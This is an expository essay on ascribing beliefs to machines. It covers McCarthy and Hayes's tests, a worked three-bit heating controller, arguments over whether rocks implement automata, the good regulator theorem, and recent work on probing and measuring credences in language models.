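# Whether Part of a Machine Can Reason, Observe and Act on Its Beliefs

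## The tests McCarthy and Hayes proposed for belief in a machine

People say that a cash machine thinks an account is empty, or that a thermostat thinks the room is cold. Philosophers and computer scientists both study when such remarks are correct, and which facts about the machine would make them correct. Belief in this sense is an attitude towards a proposition, which is anything that can be true or false, such as *it is hot outside*. Somebody can also want a proposition to be true, or suppose it for the sake of argument, and philosophers call all of these propositional attitudes.

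John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, and Patrick Hayes gave an early and unusually exact treatment of belief in machines in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). The paper laid the groundwork for a program that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a course of action will reach its goal. Such a program needs facts to work from, and its designers need to say what it is for a machine to hold a fact. McCarthy and Hayes chose to build on "structures apparent to introspection", above all knowledge of facts, rather than define intelligence by outward behaviour alone. They admitted that this was risky because people may be wrong about how their own minds work, and something with a quite different internal organisation might behave intelligently.

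### Automata, states and signals

An automaton is a system that moves from state to state in steps, where its present state and the signals it receives fix its next state. The state is whatever about the system's present condition makes a difference to what it does later. A signal is a value that arrives or leaves along a line. A large automaton can consist of smaller ones that signal to each other. McCarthy and Hayes call the parts subautomata; *subsystem* is a plainer word. For a subsystem 1 that receives the signal on line 2, they write:

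a₁(t+1) = A₁(a₁(t), s₂(t))

s₂(t) = S₂(a₂(t))

The function A₁ takes the state of subsystem 1 at time t and the signal on line 2, and returns the state of subsystem 1 one step later. The signal on line 2 depends only on the state of subsystem 2, which sends it. The starting states and the inputs from outside determine everything that happens afterward.

McCarthy and Hayes proposed to regard each person in a room as one subsystem and the surroundings as one or more others, though how to draw those boundaries is a separate problem. They acknowledge that this is hopeless as a practical description. A subsystem that represented one person's knowledge might need 2^(10^10) states, and nobody knows a person well enough to list them. The model does offer a way to give everyday words exact meanings.

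McCarthy and Hayes's treatment of the word *can* shows the method. In one example, three subsystems all start in state 0. At each step, subsystem 2 adds to its state the number subsystem 1 sends plus twice the number subsystem 3 sends. Subsystem 1 sends 2 at the first step and 1 at every later step, while subsystem 3 always sends 0. Subsystem 2 therefore runs through 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and never reaches 1. To test whether subsystem 1 can put subsystem 2 in state 1, one cuts the line from subsystem 1 and feeds in numbers by hand. A 1 at the first step works, so subsystem 1 can do it, although it never will. Subsystem 3 cannot, because its line carries only 0 or 1, and with either value the 2 from subsystem 1 takes subsystem 2 past state 1 at the first step.

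Causation is defined in the same way. A subsystem caused a condition if a change in the subsystem's output would have prevented it. Researchers now call this kind of step an intervention, in which one changes a single internal state or input, leaves the rest alone, and sees what follows. The definition of causation matters here because one of the tests for belief uses the word "cause".

### Six questions about a belief predicate

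McCarthy and Hayes spend only about a page on belief, call their ideas on it "tentative", and do not define it outright. They begin with a belief predicate, B(s, w), where s is a state of some subsystem p and w is a proposition. B(s, w) is true if p counts as believing w when it is in state s. The predicate works like a lookup table that an outside observer draws up. They then ask six questions about the predicate.

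1. Are p's beliefs consistent, and are they correct?
2. Does p reason? That is, do new beliefs arise that follow logically from previous ones?
3. Does p observe? That is, do true propositions about the automata connected to p cause p to believe them?
4. Does p behave rationally? When it believes that it should do something, does it do it?
5. Does p communicate in some language L? If one reads the signals on one of its input or output lines as text in L, does the line carry beliefs to or from p?
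6. Is p self-conscious? Does it have "a fair variety of correct beliefs" about its own beliefs and about the processes that change them?

McCarthy and Hayes write that if the answers to questions 1 to 4 are yes for some predicate, that is "certainly remarkable", and they would feel "fully entitled" to consider the predicate a reasonable notion of belief.

The questions are asked of a whole predicate because a single statement of belief is too easy to make true. Anyone can write a predicate on which a doorstop believes, in every state, that Paris is in France. That belief is consistent and correct, but no new belief ever follows from it, nothing in the room causes the doorstop to believe anything, and the doorstop has no beliefs about what to do. A single predicate that held up under all four questions would be remarkable. McCarthy and Hayes make the general point that a suitable B is easy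 to construct for any one statement, so a claim about what something believes rests on a larger system of claims, which has to be validated as a whole.

The four tests each concern a different aspect of the automaton. The consistency test applies to a single state, which passes if all the beliefs that B assigns to it could be true together. Whether they are true is a separate matter of correctness. The reasoning test concerns how one state leads to the next, the observation test concerns the incoming lines, and the action test concerns the outgoing lines.

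McCarthy and Hayes claim that an observer may speak of belief when all four tests are passed, but they do not say that failing one rules belief out. The tests do not require communication or self-consciousness, so something that never speaks and has no beliefs about itself could still qualify.

The word "should" is odd in the action question, but it fits a program that the same paper describes a few pages earlier. The Missouri program checks each step of a proof that an experimenter gives it, instead of looking for plans itself. Once the proof establishes that the program should perform some action, the program performs it. For this program, answering yes to the action question would state a rule that the program was designed to follow.

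### McCarthy's restatement and his reasons

Ten years later, in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) distinguished between when it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine and when it is useful. The ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps somebody understand the machine's structure, predict its behavior, or repair it.

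McCarthy later softens the tests of 1969. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, but full consistency is not required, since describing people and machines sometimes seems to call for an inconsistent set. The set should contain the sufficiently obvious consequences of its members, and new beliefs may be merely "plausible" consequences of old ones, where the 1969 tests required logical ones. Beliefs may come from observation or from several other sources, including messages in some language. They no longer have to be true for an attribution to be good, as long as the attribution fits the machine. McCarthy also adds criteria, such as economy, for preferring one predicate to another.

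The action test changes the most, from a yes-or-no question to a matter of degree. A machine's goals are those of its beliefs, if any, that have the form "It would be good if ...". The machine is rational so far as it "does what it believes will achieve its goals", and an attribution of beliefs is better the more of the machine's behaviour it explains in this way. McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, an article for general readers, made this the central principle for ascribing beliefs and goals of any kind.

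Why bother, though, when the machine is a program and somebody has the complete listing? McCarthy takes this objection in its sharpest form. The listing determines what the program will do in any environment, and one can find out by simulating the two together, with no mention of belief. He has six replies:

- The listing does not show what state the program is in at a given moment, and the facts one can gather about that state may be easiest to express as beliefs and goals.
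- A simulation may run a billion times too slowly, or need starting conditions that nobody has.
- Beliefs can support general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations would yield.
- They may be easier to understand than the details of the listing.
- They are likely to be close to what the designer had in mind, so a repairer can diagnose a fault as a false belief and then look up only how the program represents that belief and how it arose.
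- The difference between two programs may come out most clearly as a difference in what they believe.

McCarthy's example of the repair job is a time-sharing system, a program that divides one large computer among many users. Suppose a user reports that a program never gets its turn. The cause may be that the system believes, for example, that this user has just had a turn, has used up a quota, or is asking for something unavailable. One can often check these guesses with very little knowledge of how the system works inside.

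McCarthy also considers robots that know the laws of their world. He imagines them as patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each on or off, in which a simple rule about the eight neighbouring cells sets each cell's next state. Patterns in this grid can act as full computers, and these robots know both the rule and the exact starting layout. They could simulate their world's whole history, but only more slowly than it happens, so the simulation would never catch up with the present. No shortcut could work for every layout, because a robot that had one could predict its own next move and then make a different one. A robot that wanted to do well among the others would therefore have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to them, though McCarthy says he has no idea how to prove this last step.

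All six reasons stem from the limits of the person or robot describing the machine. McCarthy himself calls them epistemological, meaning that they concern what one can come to know. They are good reasons to think that talk of belief is useful, but they don't settle whether the machine believes anything in a further sense that would matter even to an observer with unlimited time.

Chalmers (2025) makes much the same case for present systems in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. An explanation that mentions only the algorithm may be too hard for people to follow, may predict an action without showing why the system took it, and may miss generalisations. Chalmers grants that such an explanation will often predict better.

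### The thermostat

The best-known and smallest example in the 1979 paper is a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy gives it a belief predicate with only three possible beliefs, which are that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He ascribes one goal to it, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on, and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

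McCarthy then applies the tests to the thermostat. Its beliefs are consistent, they arise from observation, and they lead to action that suits its goal, but it does no reasoning. He says the beliefs are consistent because they are independent of one another, which is an odd reason, since "too hot" and "too cold" exclude each other. A simpler reason is that the predicate ascribing beliefs to the thermostat never assigns more than one of the three at a time. Although the thermostat fails the reasoning test, McCarthy still calls the attribution of beliefs legitimate, "partly as a provocation" to people who think such talk is sloppy.

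McCarthy does not claim that ascribing beliefs to thermostats is very important, since their operation is easy to understand without it. The ascription does capture something that thermostats of different construction have in common, because the three beliefs stay the same while the devices that measure and represent temperature vary. The later article explains why so trivial a case is worth including. Nobody would need the concept of belief if there were only thermostats to think about, just as nobody would need the concept of number if there were only zero and one. Nor does a machine's complexity determine whether beliefs can readily be ascribed to it. A car is far more complicated than a thermostat, but it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car.

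Two of McCarthy's cases are somewhat hard to fit to the tests. In the first, somebody has cut the wires from the thermostat to the furnace. McCarthy would still like to say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because that description will help the person who comes to fix it, even though the belief no longer leads to any heating. The second case comes from the instructions for an electric blanket, which tell the buyer not to leave the control on a cold window sill, where it will "think" the entire room is cold. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* defends this wording and would even drop the quotation marks. The control accurately senses the air around it, but its belief about the room is false.

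Chalmers more cautiously suggests that a thermostat may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense but plausibly has representations and goals. He proposes calling such states "generalized propositional attitudes", so that people can study them without first deciding whether the system has a mind.

### A heating controller with three bits

The thermostat gives the reasoning test nothing to work on, since none of its beliefs could follow from the others. It also has no belief about what it should do, only a goal that an observer assigns to it. A slightly larger machine has room for both. Consider a heating controller with three bits of memory: c stands for the room being cold, o for the window being open, and h for the judgment that the heater should run. Two sensors send it signals, x for cold and y for an open window, and one line runs out to the heater. At each tick of its clock the controller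 updates all three bits together:

c(t+1) = x(t)

o(t+1) = y(t)

h(t+1) = c(t) and not o(t)

Here x(t) and y(t) are the sensor signals that arrive between tick t and tick t+1. The bits c and o copy the sensors, while h depends on the values of c and o at the previous tick. The heater runs whenever h is 1. In McCarthy and Hayes's 1969 terms, the controller is a subsystem with eight states, two input lines and one output line. Its belief predicate gives the bits their obvious meanings.

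| Bit | When the bit is 1, the controller believes | When the bit is 0, the controller believes |
|---|---|---|
| c | The room is cold. | The room is not cold. |
| o | The window is open. | The window is not open. |
| h | The heater should run. | The heater should not run. |

B(s, w) is false for every other proposition, so the controller has exactly three beliefs in any state. It has no beliefs about the past, about itself, or about the rule in its wiring that connects cold rooms and closed windows with heating.

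Suppose the controller starts in a warm room with the window closed and all its bits at 0. The room turns cold before the first tick, and before the second tick somebody opens the window and leaves it open.

| Tick | Cold signal copied (x) | Window signal copied (y) | c | o | h | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | on |
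| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | off |

At tick 1 the controller believes that the room is cold and the window is not open, but h still reflects the warm room of tick 0, so the heater stays off. At tick 2 h reflects the cold room and the heater comes on, just as o registers the open window. At tick 3 h reflects the open window, and the heater goes off.

### From automata to language models

Anybody can write out the controller's eight states, but the machines that now raise the question of belief most sharply are far too large for that. Researchers have had to find other ways to examine their states.

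A language model is a neural network, a large mesh of simple arithmetic units, that a developer trains to continue text. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software around the network randomly draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text so far, called the context, and repeats the process. If the random draw counts as an input signal, the network and this software together form an automaton in the sense McCarthy and Hayes used in 1969. Training sets the weights, the numbers that govern the computation, which then stay fixed while the context changes. The weights together with a particular context make up an instance. The distinction between the weights and an instance matters because Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that a model's apparent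 beliefs shift as it works through a problem. Developers also run language models as agents, with other software carrying out the commands in the model's text so that its output reaches files, websites and programs.

Activations are the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an input. Chalmers estimates that one central list of them in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, has over 10,000 numbers for each token. He also suggests that a judgment that is active at the moment would be in the activations, while a standing belief, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which a person keeps even while asleep, would be in the weights.

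A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. In an experiment that Chalmers discusses, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and then trained probes on its activations. One probe successfully distinguished positions with a black tile on square e4 from positions without one. A probe like this amounts to a belief predicate for a single proposition, since it takes a state and gives a yes or no. To train a probe, researchers need to know the true answers, which are easy to get for a board game and hard to get for most other subjects.

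A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the board, but not that the network uses it. To test this, the researchers intervened, changing the activations from the pattern for a black tile on e4 to the pattern for a white one. The network then chose moves that suited a white tile. This is like cutting a signal line in McCarthy and Hayes's 1969 proposal, because the experimenter replaces a value that the network had computed.

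Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that a model produces before its answer or action, and it feeds back into the model's later steps. Chalmers warns against reading it as a list of the model's beliefs, although its ordinary sentences make it look like one. It is often unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes the process that led to the answer, and it probably also leaves out a good deal.

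The 1969 belief predicate allows only yes or no, but a language model's belief is often better described by a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Smolin and Wilder treat a model's credence as a hidden quantity that can be inferred from its answers. They took 500 cases in each of three domains, one of which was deciding whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease. They asked about each case in 16 ways, including as a probability, as a plain decision and as a bet at stated odds. They used some of the answers to infer one credence for each case, then used that credence to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the cases correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, and for weaker models they did much worse. This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring what McCarthy meant by a useful attribution,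 though only for questions with a single yes-or-no unknown.

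## How to choose between rival attributions of belief

The heating controller's three bits came with a table of their meanings. Nothing in the wiring supplied that table, so someone else could draw up a different one. McCarthy and Hayes noted in 1969 that a suitable predicate is easy to construct for any single belief, so an observer has to test whole predicates. Two of them may both do well, which leaves the problem of how to choose between them.

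### Criteria that judge whole predicates

For one machine of known structure, someone can write down a belief predicate, B(s, p), where s is a state of the machine and p is a sentence, used in place of the proposition w. McCarthy thought it impossible to generalise this into a single formula that would give the beliefs of any machine in any world, so in 1979 he proposed a second-order definition instead. A second-order predicate applies to first-order predicates, which themselves apply to things such as states and sentences. McCarthy's is β(W, M, B), which is true when B is a "good" notion of belief for machine M in world W, meaning that B agrees with people's ideas of what M would believe.

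β is a list of criteria. Besides the ones about consistency, consequences and goals, McCarthy asks that the set of beliefs should not change too rapidly as the machine's state changes. If the machine makes assertions, they should be among its beliefs, unless the observer also ascribes to it a goal that involves lying. If B₂ assigns every belief that B₁ does and some extra ones, but B₁ accounts for all the same state changes and outputs, then B₁ is better. The best predicate for a stone therefore assigns no beliefs, because a stone does nothing that needs accounting for. The same applies to a doorstop that is said to believe Paris is in France.

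Several belief predicates may still meet the criteria. McCarthy's rule is that the machine believes p in state s if it does so under all the "reasonably good" predicates. His thermostat example has a rival predicate of this kind, under which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature should be and another about what it is. McCarthy was not sure which predicate was better, though the rival is more useful to someone who suspects the thermometer is faulty. On a chilly evening, the thermostat believes "the room is too cold" under the original predicate, and, say, "the room should be at 20 degrees" and "the room is at 18 degrees" under the rival. The two lists have no sentence in common, but the criterion about obvious consequences adds "the room is too cold" to the second, so the thermostat has that belief under both predicates.

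McCarthy uses an analogy with cryptograms to explain why good predicates can be expected to agree on much. The solver guesses both the type of cipher and the meaning of its symbols, and stops after finding a cipher that would turn a plausible message into the cryptogram. Nobody proves that the solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the cryptogram is very short. If each letter stands for some other letter, XQX could be "dad", "eye" or "pop", but a full page will almost never have two readings, because the same substitutions have to make sense everywhere. β corresponds to the general idea of enciphering, and B to the particular cipher.

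McCarthy expected machines of practical interest to be more like the page than the three letters. He argued that if radically different predicates did equally well, people would notice ambiguities they could not resolve in what their acquaintances believe. But if somebody designs a program to store sentences in memory and reason from them, one would hope that the criteria favour the predicate on which the program believes those sentences, and McCarthy admits that it would be embarrassing if they favoured an entirely different set just as much.

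### Rocks, walls and the heating controller

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), as Shagrir summarises it, Hilary Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary open system realises every abstract finite automaton. If he was right, the problem of choosing between rival attributions arises for every such system. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, works through the proof using the example of a rock from 12:00 to 12:07.

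A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its changing surroundings keeps altering it slightly. Suppose its states during seven successive minutes are s₁ to s₇, and an automaton alternates between two states, A and B. If we define a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method works for any stretch of time and any automaton without inputs. Searle made a similar claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, saying that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same form as the program.

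If f maps each state s of the rock to a state of the automaton, and B is a belief predicate for the automaton, then B(f(s), w) is a belief predicate for the rock. Under this predicate, the rock always has the same beliefs as the automaton.

The heating controller is small enough to test this on. In the run described earlier, the room turned cold, somebody opened the window, and the controller went through four of its eight states. Here is a contrived predicate for that run, alongside the intended one.

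| Tick | c, o, h | Intended beliefs | Contrived beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | The room is not cold. The window is not open. The heater should not run. | (none) |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | The room is cold. The window is not open. The heater should not run. | Socrates is a man. |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | The room is cold. The window is open. The heater should run. | Socrates is a man. All men are mortal. |
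| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | The room is cold. The window is open. The heater should not run. | Socrates is a man. All men are mortal. Socrates is mortal. |

Over these four ticks, the contrived predicate assigns consistent beliefs, and it meets the reasoning test because the new belief at tick 3 follows logically from the previous two. It also assigns fewer beliefs than the intended predicate. This doesn't count in its favour, because McCarthy's preference for fewer beliefs applies only when they account for the machine's behaviour, and beliefs about Socrates don't account for anything the heater does.

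Chalmers has a more general reply, which is that Putnam matched the rock only to a trace, the record of one run of the automaton. To implement the automaton, the rock must go to b whenever it is in a, however it got there. Putnam shows only that it went from a to b that afternoon, and a slightly different afternoon might have put it in a state his recipe doesn't cover. Something in the rock must also correspond to each of the automaton's transitions that didn't occur on that run.

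The run used only three of the controller's 32 transitions (eight states times four combinations of sensor signals). If somebody had shut the window again just before tick 3, the controller would have gone from 1, 1, 1 to 1, 0, 0. On the contrived predicate, it would then have forgotten that all men are mortal instead of concluding that Socrates is. Assigning beliefs to the four states that the run never reached would not help. Given the same sensor signals, the controller goes to the same next state from 1, 1, 1 as from 0, 0, 0, because h becomes 0 in both cases and the other two bits copy the sensors. So if it reliably concludes from 1, 1, 1 that Socrates is mortal, it reliably concludes the same from 0, 0, 0, where it has no premises. On the intended predicate, by contrast, the controller judges in all 32 cases that the heater should run exactly when it believed, one tick earlier, that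 the room was cold and the window was not open.

Chalmers then objects to his own reply. He imagines a rock with a clock, a part that goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays wherever somebody sets it. One dial setting can represent the run that occurred, and other settings can represent the automaton's states that did not come up. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs, even on the stricter definition. Chalmers answers that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because each of their states has only one possible successor.

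Contriving an implementation is harder when the automaton takes inputs, but still possible. The object now needs a memory that records every input, so that each input history leaves it in a different state. One can then map that state to whatever state the automaton would have reached. Suppose one machine outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. With a dial and an input memory, the first machine counts as an implementation of the second. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but accepts it for automata whose states have no internal structure.

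His solution is to require the automaton's state to be a list of components. Each component has its own region of the physical system and must change correctly for every combination of values of the others. The three bits of the heating controller are components in this sense. McCarthy had similarly treated "what if" statements as claims within a theory that divides the world into quantities one can change separately. Cheating now requires every component to store the previous state of all the components. With three components, the cheating system triples in size at each step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size.

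Chalmers admits two unresolved problems. An astronomically large cheat is still logically possible, and the rule about separate regions is too strict for ordinary computers, which move a stored value from place to place as space becomes free.

Not everyone accepts that unrealised possibilities should matter. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, gives up Putnam's full conclusion but defends a weaker one, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. Chalmers mentions a related worry of Tim Maudlin's. Cutting a connection that is idle at the moment changes what would have happened under other conditions but not what does happen, so it is hard to see how the cut could alter anyone's conscious experience.

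That objection has some force when applied to experience, but much less when applied to belief in McCarthy's sense. People ascribe beliefs to a machine to predict what it will do in circumstances that have not arisen, and a predicate that fits only the past is no use to a repairer. The observation test also depends on what causes a belief, and McCarthy and Hayes defined causes by what would have happened otherwise.

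Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation, one that mentions causal relations among a program's states, could probably block the result about the wall. His deeper objection was that a physical state counts as a symbol only relative to some observer. Chalmers grants that most systems implement several automata and that an observer can choose which to describe, but he holds that whether the description fits is a matter of fact. Shagrir thinks even this concession undermines the idea that implementing the right automaton is sufficient for having a mind. For attributions of belief, it leaves the problem of choosing among a few predicates that all fit, which is a smaller problem than Putnam's.

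### Beliefs for anything that does its job

One theorem shows how easily the predicate "believes" can fit a system. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that their proof covers only some regulators. It proves that an observer can always interpret any regulator as having beliefs about what it regulates, even if the regulator doesn't resemble it.

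The regulator is modelled as a Moore machine, which has a set of states X, a readout function r that gives the action for each state, and an update function u that gives the next state from the present state and a sensor value. (The subsystems of McCarthy and Hayes are also Moore machines, though not called that.) The environment has a set of states Y. Given its present state and the regulator's action, it moves to a next state and returns a sensor value. The observer chooses a good set G, which contains the pairs of regulator state and environment state that count as success. A regulating set R is a non-empty set of pairs that lies inside G and in which every pair leads to a pair in R. The machine is a good regulator if such a set exists, because it will then succeed forever from any starting point in R.

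Suppose a thermostat has two states, *on* and *off*. Each minute the room warms by one degree if the thermostat is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The sensor then reports "low" at 19 degrees or less, "middle" at 20, and "high" at 21 or more. A "low" report sets the thermostat to on, "high" sets it to off, and "middle" leaves it unchanged. The good set is all pairs of state and temperature with a temperature from 19 to 21. If the thermostat starts *on* at 19, it moves to *on* at 20, *off* at 21, and *off* at 20, then returns to *on* at 19. These four pairs are a regulating set.

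Virgo and colleagues read the beliefs straight off this set:

ψ(x) = all the environment states y for which the pair (x, y) is in R

So ψ(*on*) is {19, 20} and ψ(*off*) is {20, 21}. When the thermostat is on, it believes the room is at 19 or 20 degrees.

An arbitrary map of this sort would mean little, so they require a consistent belief map, one whose beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. The reasoner takes every environment state that seems possible, works out where the action would lead from each, and discards any result that does not match the new sensor value. The remaining states must all be in the set that ψ assigns to the machine's next state. In the example, the thermostat is on and believes {19, 20}. Heating leads to {20, 21}. If the sensor reads "high", only 21 remains, and the thermostat switches off and believes {20, 21}, which includes 21. If the sensor reads "middle",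 only 20 remains, but the thermostat stays on and believes {19, 20}. It has lost the information that the temperature is not 19, which the definition allows.

The proof translates three conditions on R into conditions on belief. The first is that R has no exits, meaning that if (x, y) is in R, the next pair is too. In terms of belief, this means that for every y the machine in state x considers possible, the environment moves to a state that the machine will consider possible in its own next state. This is what it means for ψ to be consistent. R lies inside G exactly when everything the machine considers possible would satisfy its goal, and R is non-empty exactly when in some state the machine considers at least one thing possible. Since each condition on R is equivalent to its translation, good regulators are precisely the machines that an observer can read, by this map, as updating their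 beliefs consistently and believing at every step that their goal is met.

It follows that a doorstop has beliefs. It has only one state, so ψ gives it a single belief, that the world is somewhere in R, and this belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept the result and call the interpretation trivial. Their example at the other extreme is a detective who interviews witnesses and rules out suspects, and whose beliefs would change with every clue. They do not yet have a measure of how trivial an interpretation is. McCarthy's economy criterion at least counts against attributing a belief to the doorstop, since a belief that never changes explains no behaviour.

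The theorem does not determine a single interpretation either. The observer decides what to treat as the machine, what goal to give it, and which regulating set to use. Suppose any temperature from 18 to 22 degrees meets the goal. The four pairs above are still a regulating set, but so is a larger set, under which the thermostat in its *on* state believes only that the room is between 18 and 21 degrees. The wiring and the goal are the same, and both belief maps are consistent. Under McCarthy's rule, the observer would attribute the weaker belief, because it obviously follows from the stronger one and so both maps support it.

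As long as the thermostat and the room stay inside R, beliefs attributed in this way must also be true. If somebody leaves a door open and the room drops to 10 degrees, the thermostat is on and falsely believes {19, 20}, and the theorem no longer applies.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, had earlier set a stricter requirement. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem under uncertainty, with hidden states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads to new hidden states and sensor values, and a reward for each action in each hidden state. The solver cannot see the hidden state, so it keeps a probability for each one, updates these by Bayes' theorem, and picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward. For Biehl and Virgo, a machine counts as solving a POMDP if its states can be mapped to such probabilities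 so that the probabilities change exactly as Bayes' theorem requires and the machine's output in every state is the best action given those probabilities.

Their example has two hidden states. The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of hidden state 1. The machine takes action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose m is 0. The machine is then certain of hidden state 2 and takes action 1, which leads to each hidden state with probability 1/2. The sensor then gives the value 1 with probability 1/5 in hidden state 1 and 3/5 in hidden state 2. If the sensor gives 1, the probability of hidden state 1 should become 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25, and the machine's update rule does change m from 0 to 0.25.

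Biehl and Virgo compare the machine only with the decision problem, not with its actual environment, so it can have perfectly consistent beliefs about a world that does not exist. That is closer to ordinary belief, which can be entirely wrong. They offer the method as an alternative to Daniel Dennett's proposal, which is to treat something as an agent when doing so improves one's predictions. Under their method, a machine that reasons only approximately, or sometimes acts badly, does not qualify. The method also has a gap, because the reward exists only in the interpretation, which the observer supplies. If the reward is the same for every action in every hidden state, then every action is optimal, and a machine that updates its beliefs properly can meet the second condition whatever it does.

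### Beliefs, goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about a person's goals from behaviour alone. They represent the goals by a reward function R and the behaviour by a policy, which lists what the person does in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and any false beliefs, forgetfulness or bias are part of the planner. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if applying p to R gives the observed policy. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation cannot help.

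Any reward function can be paired with a planner so that the two together fit the observed policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it is given. Armstrong and Mindermann call the one-line proof trivial.

Consider a controller that turns on the heater after a "cold" signal and leaves it off after a "warm" one. Heating costs something, and so does leaving a cold room unheated. The expected loss from not heating is the credence that the room is cold multiplied by the loss if it is. All four of these attributions fit the controller's behaviour:

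| Attribution | Credence in "cold room" after each signal | Loss if a cold room goes unheated | Cost of heating | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 0.9 after "cold", 0.1 after "warm" | 10 | 2 | Smaller expected loss |
| Doubtful but anxious | 0.45 after "cold", 0.05 after "warm" | 20 | 2 | Smaller expected loss |
| Perverse and incompetent | 0.9 after "cold", 0.1 after "warm" | −10 | −2 | Larger expected loss |
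| Indifferent | Any | 0 | 0 | Fixed rule: heat after "cold" |

The sensible controller expects to lose 9 by not heating after "cold" and 1 by not heating after "warm", so it pays the 2 for heating only after "cold". The doubtful but anxious controller has half the credence and twice the loss, so it also expects to lose 9 and 1. These two would act alike at any price of heating. The perverse controller would like the room cold and the fuel wasted, but it picks the option it likes least. After "cold" it expects to gain 9 by not heating and 2 by heating, so it heats. After "warm" it expects to gain 1 by not heating and 2 by heating, so it does not heat. It therefore keeps the room as comfortable as the sensible controller does.

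An experimenter might offer bets at stated odds, as Smolin and Wilder did with language models. But this separates credences from stakes only if the payoffs matter to the model as described in the question.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations would not rule out the perverse controller. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, given a reasonable programming language. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes little more than two minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, because any explanation that fits already contains the policy and these add almost nothing to it. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that just follows the policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for doing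 whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the action with the largest immediate reward.

They also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to include all the detail of human error. For example, people will pay a different amount for goods just after seeing an irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

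McCarthy's economy criterion counts beliefs rather than the length of a program, but it doesn't favor the sensible controller over the perverse one either, because both have the same beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also bears on McCarthy's argument that good attributions are nearly unique, which he based on how rarely people find their acquaintances hopelessly ambiguous. They agree that people's judgments of one another often match, but they explain this by shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, and no amount of observation can supply them. If this is right, some of the agreement McCarthy noticed came from the observers' shared assumptions, and he had less reason to expect it for machines unlike people.

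However, the proof concerns only outward behaviour, while McCarthy's predicates apply to internal states. Somebody who opens the controller may find a stored 0.9 that rises and falls with the sensor signal, and a stored 10 that never changes. If the room is cold nine times out of ten after that signal, it is natural to read the 0.9 as a credence and the 10 as a stake. That reading still assumes that the machine's beliefs are mostly accurate.

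### Four standards for language models

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) puts the same assumption first among the standards it proposes for language models. It too recommends looking inside the model. Researchers can test whether a person thinks P more likely than Q by offering a choice between a dollar if P and a dollar if Q, but a language model cannot receive the dollar and may not care about it. They can, however, read and alter every number in the network and restart it from the same state as often as they like. The paper was written about models that mostly answered prompts. Today's agents provide far more behaviour to study, but researchers still cannot use it to separate beliefs from goals without further assumptions.

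"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" proposes four standards for judging whether an internal representation counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The better a representation does on them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief. If none of a model's representations does well, then according to the paper there is little point in saying that the model has beliefs.

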